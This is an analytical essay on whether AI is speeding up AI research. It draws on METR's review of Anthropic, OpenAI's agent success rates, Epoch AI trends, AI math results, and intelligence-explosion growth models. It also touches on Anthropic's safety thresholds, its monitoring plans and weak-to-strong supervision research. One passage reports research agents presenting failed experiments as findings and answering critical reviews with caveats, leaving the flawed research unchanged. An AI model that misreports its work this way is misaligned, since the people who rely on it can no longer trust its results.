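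Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing fully autonomously. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

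This is what someone who held the multiplier view would expect at this stage. But the AECI result alone cannot confirm that view, because the line would also get steeper if an assistant suggested one training method that no employee would ever have found. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which changes improved the models and whether a person or an AI thought of them. McCandlish says Anthropic chose not to publish "exactly what is driving the speedup".

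METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Twelve times as productive, or twice as fast

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate in informal Slack polls. Those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the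 same as a gain for the company.

METR was already wary of such answers because of one of its own experiments. In a 2025 randomised trial, open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and others without it. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them faster.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness, since the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, METR began a second study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. METR paid developers $50 an hour and had them describe each task before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. They then recorded how long the task took (METR, 2026). METR found that this kind of measurement had become more difficult as AI spread. The method relies on people who are willing to do a task without AI when assigned to. A developer who depends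 on agents has good reason to stay out of such a study or withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, and the remaining tasks will then make AI look less useful than it is.

The lesson about self-reports has held up better. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and pointed to METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

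Still, the gap between a 12-fold gain for staff and a twofold gain in progress is smaller than it looks. Suppose the employees are right about their productivity, and that being 12 times as productive helps the company as much as working 12 times faster. Under Redwood Research's formula, software progress would then be 3.9 times as fast if experiment compute stayed the same. Training compute would contribute no more than before, so overall progress would be 2.3 to 3 times as fast, depending on software's share of it. This is above METR's central judgement but within the range it finds plausible.

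Run in reverse, the calculation implies that if the overall pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, staff are working about 3.3 to 4.2 times as fast as they would without AI. On these assumptions, the polls are too high by a factor of about three. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the polls concern the newest model in October, whereas the AECI result covers a whole year in which staff mostly had weaker models. Employees may also have counted work that nobody would have done by hand.

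### Anthropic's threshold of two years in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to what its models can do. It has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to double the pace of progress. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

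According to the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

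METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which METR calls an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the models appear to have crossed it already, based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and the policy.

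Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on what has to double. If it is the total pace of progress, METR's central judgement puts Anthropic at the threshold. If it is only what AI adds, as Rodriguez's wording suggests, the multiplier of 1.7 derived above falls short. The total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI's contribution alone amounted to a doubling, assuming AI was still responsible for 80% of the increase. On either reading, the difference between 1.9 and 2 is unimportant because the uncertainty in every one of these figures is many times larger. A company that waited for a clear result above 2 would probably cross the threshold well before it knew, which is a good argument for taking the precautions early.

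METR had raised a related problem in its review of the February report. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument left out the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it. Much of the acceleration METR later measured is of this kind, with AI assisting people who are still in charge.

McCandlish did not contest METR's assessment and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish new safety and security measures and its own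 analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stands against the policy.

### What agents complete at OpenAI and lead at Anthropic

METR examined only Anthropic. OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, which is how often its agents succeed at work inside the company. Its figures from November 2026 group tasks by length:

| Length of task | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
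|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. This is rapid improvement from a low level. METR puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March, at 16 hours or more, but OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The companies and models differ, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The more likely reason is that METR's test tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, while much real work has neither.

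In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam centres his case against forecasts of imminent superintelligence on the gap between benchmarks and real work. He argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because they have to be scored mechanically, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping with far shorter tasks in practice. He adds that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's results would have predicted.

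This can be true even though success rates doubled or more. METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve in which success falls gradually as tasks get longer. A similar curve through OpenAI's two success rates for March reaches 50% at tasks of about 50 minutes, and the curve for October reaches 50% at about 2 hours 10 minutes. But the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These 80% figures are crude, because they lie far outside the range of the data and each curve is fitted to only two points. They still illustrate how agents can get much better at long tasks they used to fail while remaining almost as unreliable on short ones.

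Which of the two matters more for research depends on how much work a failure causes. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if a researcher can see at a glance whether the result is right, as she often can when a program either runs or crashes, but much less useful if she must repeat the analysis to find the error. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. If that remained true in October, agents finished fewer than 18% of such tasks without human help.

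Anthropic measures automation by the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post, it estimated this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from these figures that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data are weak support for this forecast, especially because the first quarter of the work that Claude took over was presumably the easiest to hand over.

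The 26% share in the index is also too small to explain a doubling of progress on its own. By Amdahl's law, if Claude fully automated 26% of the work and nothing else changed, staff would finish all of it only 1.35 times as fast. To reach the fourfold speed-up near the top of the range derived above, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about three times as fast with AI assistance. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about where the acceleration comes from.

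Neither company's figures measure how good or important the completed work is. Finishing a routine four-hour analysis and finding a better training method in the same time would each count as one success. Someone who holds the new-ability view could therefore accept all of OpenAI's low figures and still argue that they measure the wrong thing.

### Why the industry's trend has barely moved

If one leading company has doubled its pace, the progress of the whole industry might show some sign of it. Epoch AI tests for such a change by fitting eight kinds of curve to measurements of capability, from a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress, to curves that rise ever more steeply. It does this with four versions of the data. One includes every model that beat all earlier ones when it came out, and another includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google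 DeepMind. The other two turn the records into a daily series, either by holding the best score constant until a new model beats it or by drawing a line from each record to the next.

The last of these deals with changes in how often companies release models. If a company starts to release models every two months instead of every six, it sets records more often, and this alone can look like faster progress. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held up under all four methods. The same problem could affect a comparison like METR's, because Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months of one another. However, METR's result concerns how high the scores rose, not how many there were.

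The clear acceleration on Epoch AI's index came in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. This is slightly faster than the trend, but far from twice as fast.

The two findings are compatible because the industry's best score records only the leading model, and both leading models come from OpenAI. A company that starts behind can improve twice as fast as before without changing the record until it takes the lead. Epoch AI's trend also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it omits Models 2, 3 and 4, on which METR's estimate partly depends. On this account, Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but the acceleration is not yet visible in public results.

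The less flattering possibility is that Anthropic's acceleration is mostly catching up. Its models' scores before October 2025 may have understated their true ability, or the company may have adopted methods that its rivals already used. Either would produce a steep trend for about a year, followed by a return to the industry's pace. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, is consistent with this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists that figure among the assessment's important limitations but still considers the central finding significant.

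Future releases should help decide between the two. If Anthropic's models led the industry and kept improving at 1.9 times a trend of 14 points a year, they would gain about 27 points a year and stand more than 6 points above the old trend after six months. That assumes the AECI and Epoch AI's index behave alike, but anyone who tests the released models should be able to see a difference of this size. If the gains then failed to appear on messy work like that in OpenAI's figures, Naam would be right about what the benchmarks miss. The most direct evidence of how much AI itself contributes would come from an experiment in which a company randomly chose some research teams to work without the newest model for a few months. The company would risk falling behind its competitors, and staff who rely on agents might resist the experiment for the same reasons that made METR's second study of developers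 difficult.

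## Abilities that no human team has, and whether AI shows them

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, more staff or more time might have done the same. Economists' usual models of research cannot represent the difference between new abilities and faster human research. In the standard one, which Charles Jones published in 1995, progress depends on the total amount of research effort, and a researcher who is ten times as productive as another counts as ten people. This implies that enough of the first-year students in Tadepalli's example would equal Alec Radford, and that enough copies of a weak AI model would equal a strong one.

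Whether many first-year students could match Radford depends on why they don't have his ideas. Suppose each student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proposing an equally good training method this year. Among 10,000 students, there is then a 63% chance that at least one will. But the laboratory will also receive thousands of bad proposals, and it needs chips to tell the good ones from the bad. If the idea takes understanding that no first-year student has, the chance is zero and even a million students will not help. More people can make up for less ability only where each attempt has some chance of success and checking the attempts takes few resources.

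### Counting better researchers as more researchers

The Forethought model of a software intelligence explosion, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, treats an AI that does better research as a larger number of AIs. A reader of their paper objected that the data behind the model show what happens when a field adds more human-level researchers, but almost nothing about researchers with very different abilities. He imagined a person who could memorise and understand the entire internet, and who might easily see ideas that everyone else had missed. The same could happen each time a new AI became the most capable researcher in the world.

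Davidson agreed that smarter systems, rather than more or faster ones, would probably produce most of the progress, but he replied that small differences in ability can still be converted into numbers of researchers. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above average is worth three average ones, and tripling the staff makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Davidson then assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the pace by another 1.5. On these numbers, researchers who make progress ten times as fast are nearly six standard deviations above average, and his model counts each of them as about 500 average researchers. He doesn't claim that 500 average people could do what one such researcher does. He also assumes in the model that extra copies go on helping without limit, which is equally unrealistic, and he hopes that the two errors roughly cancel.

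The answer then depends on whether the factor of 1.5 holds beyond the best humans. The data leave it uncertain even within the human range. Davidson's main estimates imply that ten times as much effective training compute would make the resulting AI researchers' progress 4 times as fast. He got 2.2 times when he recalculated this using the AI 2027 survey about top and median researchers and Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker expert from a stronger one. After three of these increases, the first figure gives a 64-fold speed-up and the second about 11-fold. Davidson took the lower figure as a sign that he might have given quality too much weight, but he also doubted it because it implies that doubling effective training compute is less useful than running twice as many copies.

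He accepted that the returns to ability might be larger above the human range than within it, since the most capable researcher in the world has no competition for the ideas that only it can reach. One sign of this would be if the gap between the best researcher and the tenth best mattered more than similar gaps lower down. But people differ from each other in only some of the ways that AI differs from people. Comparing two scientists can't show how much it would help to have read every paper in their field, for example, because neither of them has. The returns could also be smaller above the human range, since extra ability might soon stop helping if noisy experiments limit what anyone can conclude from them. Davidson's method seems reasonable for a system slightly better than the best researchers, but becomes guesswork for one that is far better.

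### The apple tree

Cunningham, one of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, has also proposed a model that does without a single measure of research effort. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat each possible improvement to an algorithm as an apple on a tree. The higher it hangs, the harder it is for an AI agent to find. People can reach every apple, while agents pick faster but only up to a height λ. If the apples are spread evenly, the share still on the tree is

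λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. People and agents both pick from the lower part of the tree, but only people pick from the upper part.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money. After a tenth of a unit of spending, agents working alone have picked 25% of all the apples, and people working alone have picked 10%. After one unit, the agents are still limited to 40%, while the people have reached 63%. A company that divides its budget well starts with agents and switches to people once the agents have picked about five sixths of the apples they can reach. From then on, each unit of spending on people picks the same fraction of the remaining apples as it would have without agents.

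Each new generation of AI therefore brings a single jump in progress, whereas a multiplier would raise the pace for as long as the company used the AI. Repeated runs of an agent also don't add up as staff time does. If one run finds improvements worth a week of a professional's time, a second run does not yield another week's worth. In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents' work on well-studied optimisation problems was worth between a week and a month of professional work. They expect progress to look fairly smooth in practice, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents something new to improve.

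This version of the model assumes that people can reach every apple, which rules out the new-ability view. In a second version, which covers only AI research, agents can eventually reach higher than people. The apples that people and agents pick add to the reach of the next generation of agents. Once that reach exceeds the human limit, the equation no longer includes people, because agents already pick every apple that people could.

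Progress then depends on how densely the apples grow at that height. Suppose that each extra 1% of reach gives access to another 2% of the apples, and that each 1% of the apples adds 0.6% to the next generation's reach. Each gain in reach is then 1.2 times the one before, and progress sustains itself without people. If the same extra reach gives access to only 1% of the apples, each gain is 0.6 times the one before, and progress fades. We can't learn which case is closer to the truth from the history of human research, because it covers only the part of the tree that people can reach. AI could therefore pass the human limit and still slow down after picking a few more apples.

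The model is simple, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments and treats discoveries as independent, although one often leads to another. It also gives each agent a single height, although AI may be far ahead of people on one branch and far behind on the next. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres high, higher than any human, in a mountain range that people climb step by step. The machines sometimes get to the top of a low wall that nobody had reached, but they are bad at making partial progress that others could build on.

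### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good field in which to ask whether more people or more time would have been enough, because it is often possible to find out who worked on an open problem and for how long. Solutions written as formal proofs are also easy to check, because a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can verify every step.

One of the best candidates for a new ability is the AI-generated disproof of the unit-distance conjecture that OpenAI published in May 2026. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof came out of tests of an unreleased model. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts the disproof among the results that prove AI can make highly significant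 contributions to research mathematics.

Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within a few days. People could evidently understand and use the idea once they had seen it, but the test is whether they would have found it within a few years. The problem was famous and had been unsolved for decades, so there was little reason to expect that they would.

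On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of Astra, on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that each result cost less than $2,000, according to OpenAI. How strongly a decade without progress suggests that a problem was beyond human teams depends on how many people were trying to solve it. If three specialists each spent a week a year on a problem, they did about seven months of work in total over the decade, which a small team could have done in a summer.

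OpenAI also chose which results to announce. Its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. One of the ten results was that a non-sofic group exists. Such a group is, roughly, an infinite algebraic structure that finite rearrangements cannot approximate. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two models that were already available, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, later proved this too when people asked them in an ordinary chat. He concludes that often the only barrier was asking the right question. But the people who asked already knew that an AI had found an answer, which is a considerable hint about where to look.

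In September, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark that records failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open for their interest and difficulty. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, and it must deliver a complete proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

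Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, less than two months later. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Before the benchmark, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this difficulty. A slight increase in the number of mathematicians would not easily explain how a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty was solved within three months. OpenAI's budget may explain part of the gap between 17 and Astra's two, but the company also used a different, unreleased model.

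Outsiders have checked some results in the October release more thoroughly than others. The Next Web reported that the release contained 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without a formal proof. Even a valid Lean proof may not solve the original problem, because Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement matches the problem. For this reason, Epoch AI fixed its statements in advance, and Bloom reviewed each one that its own software had formalised. Correctness is also easier to establish than importance. A few hundred true theorems might include ten that mathematicians had badly wanted and many that nobody had seriously attempted.

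Cunningham and Shetty quote Tao making a similar point about earlier results. He said that AI had been good at going through the long tail of Erdős problems and "knocking off the easiest", with about fifty solved and some six hundred left. A competent mathematician with a few free weeks could probably have solved the easiest ones, so AI acted as a multiplier of human effort. The unit-distance disproof and some of the October solutions are more likely to reflect new abilities. Nobody can be sure about any single case, but it would be surprising if a large research programme could have produced all of them in the same few months.

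### Software flaws, optimisation records and an enzyme

If AI had new abilities in a field, the rate of discovery there might rise. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects public records from several fields and looks for a change around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

| Public record | Earlier pace | 2026 |
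|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions to the mathematician Ben Green's 100 open problems | Just under 2 a year, 2019–2025 | 3 by mid-August, one of them partial |
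| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year | No sign of acceleration |

The steepest rise is in security flaws found, where the case for a new ability is weak. Experts already knew how to find such flaws, and a company could have hired more of them. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Speed and low cost explain most of the rise. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. This is some evidence for a new ability, but it shows only that the model could do an expert's work.

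The mathematical figures come from before the October release and now look outdated. METR had already counted three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when certain equations can be reversed. A mathematician working with Claude Fable found a counterexample to it in three or more dimensions.

Of these fields, optimisation is the closest to software progress in AI. METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven public optimisation records, including the speed of training small neural networks, the compression of text and the theory of matrix multiplication. METR calls this a puzzle, because one group reported in January that it had improved on the best known solutions to all five optimisation problems it tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. Perhaps people have spent far more on finding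 security flaws than on setting optimisation records, or perhaps AI is worse at optimisation than at the other tasks. AI companies may also be making such discoveries and keeping them secret, which they have good reason to do. In that case, the public records could show no acceleration even while progress inside the companies sped up.

A claim that AI has shown a new ability can weaken when earlier human work comes to light, as in a dispute in biology. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, people were already close to the discovery, and Claude at most shortened the last part of the work.

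### From other fields to AI research

A superhuman result in another field speeds up AI progress only if it changes how companies build models, and even then the effect may be small. A disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, for example, does not make any AI model cheaper to train. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This reduced Gemini's training time by only 1% because the calculation accounts for a small part of that time, which is consistent with Amdahl's law.

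The system that produced the result might matter more. An AI that can find distant connections in mathematics might also find them in the records of old training runs. But AI research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A laboratory that receives 700 proposals for training methods can test them on small models at low cost, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a company can afford few large runs. Skill in mathematics may therefore carry over only partly to AI research, where results are more expensive to check.

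AI research provides some direct evidence. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic calls this superhuman, which is fair if the comparison is with one person working for one day.

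The 52-fold speed-up would count as a new ability, though, only if a good human team could not match it in months of work, and Anthropic gives no figure for that. A rough comparison is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on given hardware. Cunningham and Shetty report that the competitors, nearly all of them human, cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in about two years, a 32-fold speed-up. The tasks are different, but people can clearly find gains of roughly this size. Simple changes can also produce large speed-ups when the starting code is slow. In another benchmark, an agent made a program 142 times faster mainly by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library. The 52-fold result is therefore probably multiplication, though on a very large scale.

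The most important human contributions to the speedrun were more fundamental than any from AI. Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's weights during training, cut the time by 21%, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters. The two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe used standard programming techniques and saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. In a separate project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to his training code over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training around 11% faster. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them ground-breaking.

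Anthropic also gives an example of AI doing work that no single person would have taken on. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken one person four years. But eight people could have done it in six months if they had been able to divide it up. Such work can be valuable because nobody would have paid for it otherwise, but it doesn't require an ability that people lack.

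### Agents as researchers

In the same month, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents carried out a whole research project. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared findings with one another. They studied whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak model could do alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

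This is better evidence of ability than the training-code task, because the agents had to decide what to try. But they had about ten times as long as the two researchers, who put in about 80 hours between them over a week. We don't know what 20 researchers would have achieved in a week, or two researchers in ten weeks. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. An agent that can score each attempt can keep whatever works, much as it would when speeding up code. The method did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products.

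Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credits for experiments on rented chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

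The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their initial ideas were also close to the human authors' ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

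The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues see a gap between AI's ability to judge research and its ability to produce it. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good work, companies could use their judgments to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

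More agents would probably not have fixed either paper. Both agents could delegate work to more copies of the model, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. This fits the argument that quantity cannot make up for missing quality, but the human authors had the quality that was missing here. When one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to R&D World, the agent instead spent its whole budget in just over two days and could not use the remaining 100 hours or so. The result still had nearly all the same weaknesses.

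Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. R&D World adds that members of the core team had publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement was imminent, and that the team could not fully test the stronger Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits the model's help with frontier AI research. Companies now have more capable models than the two in the experiment. Still, a system that could do research beyond any human team's abilities should not have produced papers this weak, so the result is evidence against such abilities in the models of mid-2026.

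The agents lacked research taste, and Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models are acquiring it. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took a step that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the AI's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

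Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong, so a model could often win by suggesting almost anything else. These percentages therefore do not mean that the models have better taste than the researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although one Claude model judged the others. The models were also suggesting only the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen, which is a much smaller decision than choosing the investigation.

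How much taste matters is disputed. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents without much taste can do most of the work, which fits the multiplier view. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Even if most of the work is scaling and fixing, occasional large ideas could account for much of the total gain, and an AI that found one every few months instead of every few years would speed up progress far more than one that only made fixes faster.

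If new abilities appear in AI research, they will probably appear first where a company can test an idea in minutes, such as in the code that runs on its chips or the instructions it gives to a finished model. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well on these problems but to have much more difficulty with pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Testing whether a change to pre-training works at full scale is slow and expensive. No published test measures whether AI is better than people at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones.

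## When faster research keeps accelerating itself

Better research agents speed up a laboratory's progress, but the laboratory also runs out of easy ideas sooner. The remaining improvements are harder to find, so a single increase in research effort produces a burst of progress that gradually fades. Progress keeps accelerating only if each software improvement adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

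Eth and Davidson illustrate both outcomes with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company starts with one AI system that can do every part of software research and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. Suppose the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that needs 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of AI systems keeps growing. If the doublings instead need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the company has twice as many systems to write them.

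Taken literally, the second case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real software would hit physical limits first, but nobody knows how far those limits are above the efficiency of the first systems that can fully automate AI research.

### The growth equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the same idea in an equation that economists use for innovation in general. Their 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and also Eth and Davidson, so the two papers are not independent of each other. The equation is

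dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research labour, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. A λ below 1 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (Kwa's formula and the apple-picking model use the same letters for other things.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, E^λ / A^β, which rises with more labour and falls as A grows.

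If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and a company doubles its research labour once, its software then improves 1.52 times as fast as before. This one-off speed-up shrinks as ideas get harder to find, and it has disappeared by the time the software is 2.3 times as good as it was at the start.

Now suppose AI does all the research and AI labour grows in step with software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The 2.3-fold improvement in software then increases labour 2.3-fold, which is more than the doubling that produced it, so progress keeps getting faster. If β is 0.75, doubling the labour makes software only 1.74 times as good. Labour then grows by less than the original doubling, and the acceleration fades.

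The ratio λ/β, which economists call r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is 1.2 in the first example and 0.8 in the second. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 93% as long as the last, and at r = 0.8 it takes about 111% as long. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

These changes are small. Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, with r at 1.2 and λ at 0.6, progress would take about five years to become ten times as fast, and software would have to become ten billion times as efficient along the way. That much improvement may be impossible on fixed hardware.

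Software can improve a lot even if progress eventually fizzles. Forethought considers a company whose software doubles in one month just after full automation, with r at 0.7 and no duplicated work. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year. In the first year, the size of the initial jump can matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

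### Where estimates of r come from

If software has improved at a steady rate, growing research effort must have offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. In one rough example from Forethought, the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That would make r about 4. Forethought rightly puts little weight on this figure, because most graduates never work on such algorithms.

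Better estimates cover a single field and count its researchers. Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI produced several, which Forethought collects. Epoch AI later returned to the question in Ho and Whitfill's post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Davidson and Houlden chose their value of r for the Forethought model that treats an improvement in researchers' quality as an increase in their number.

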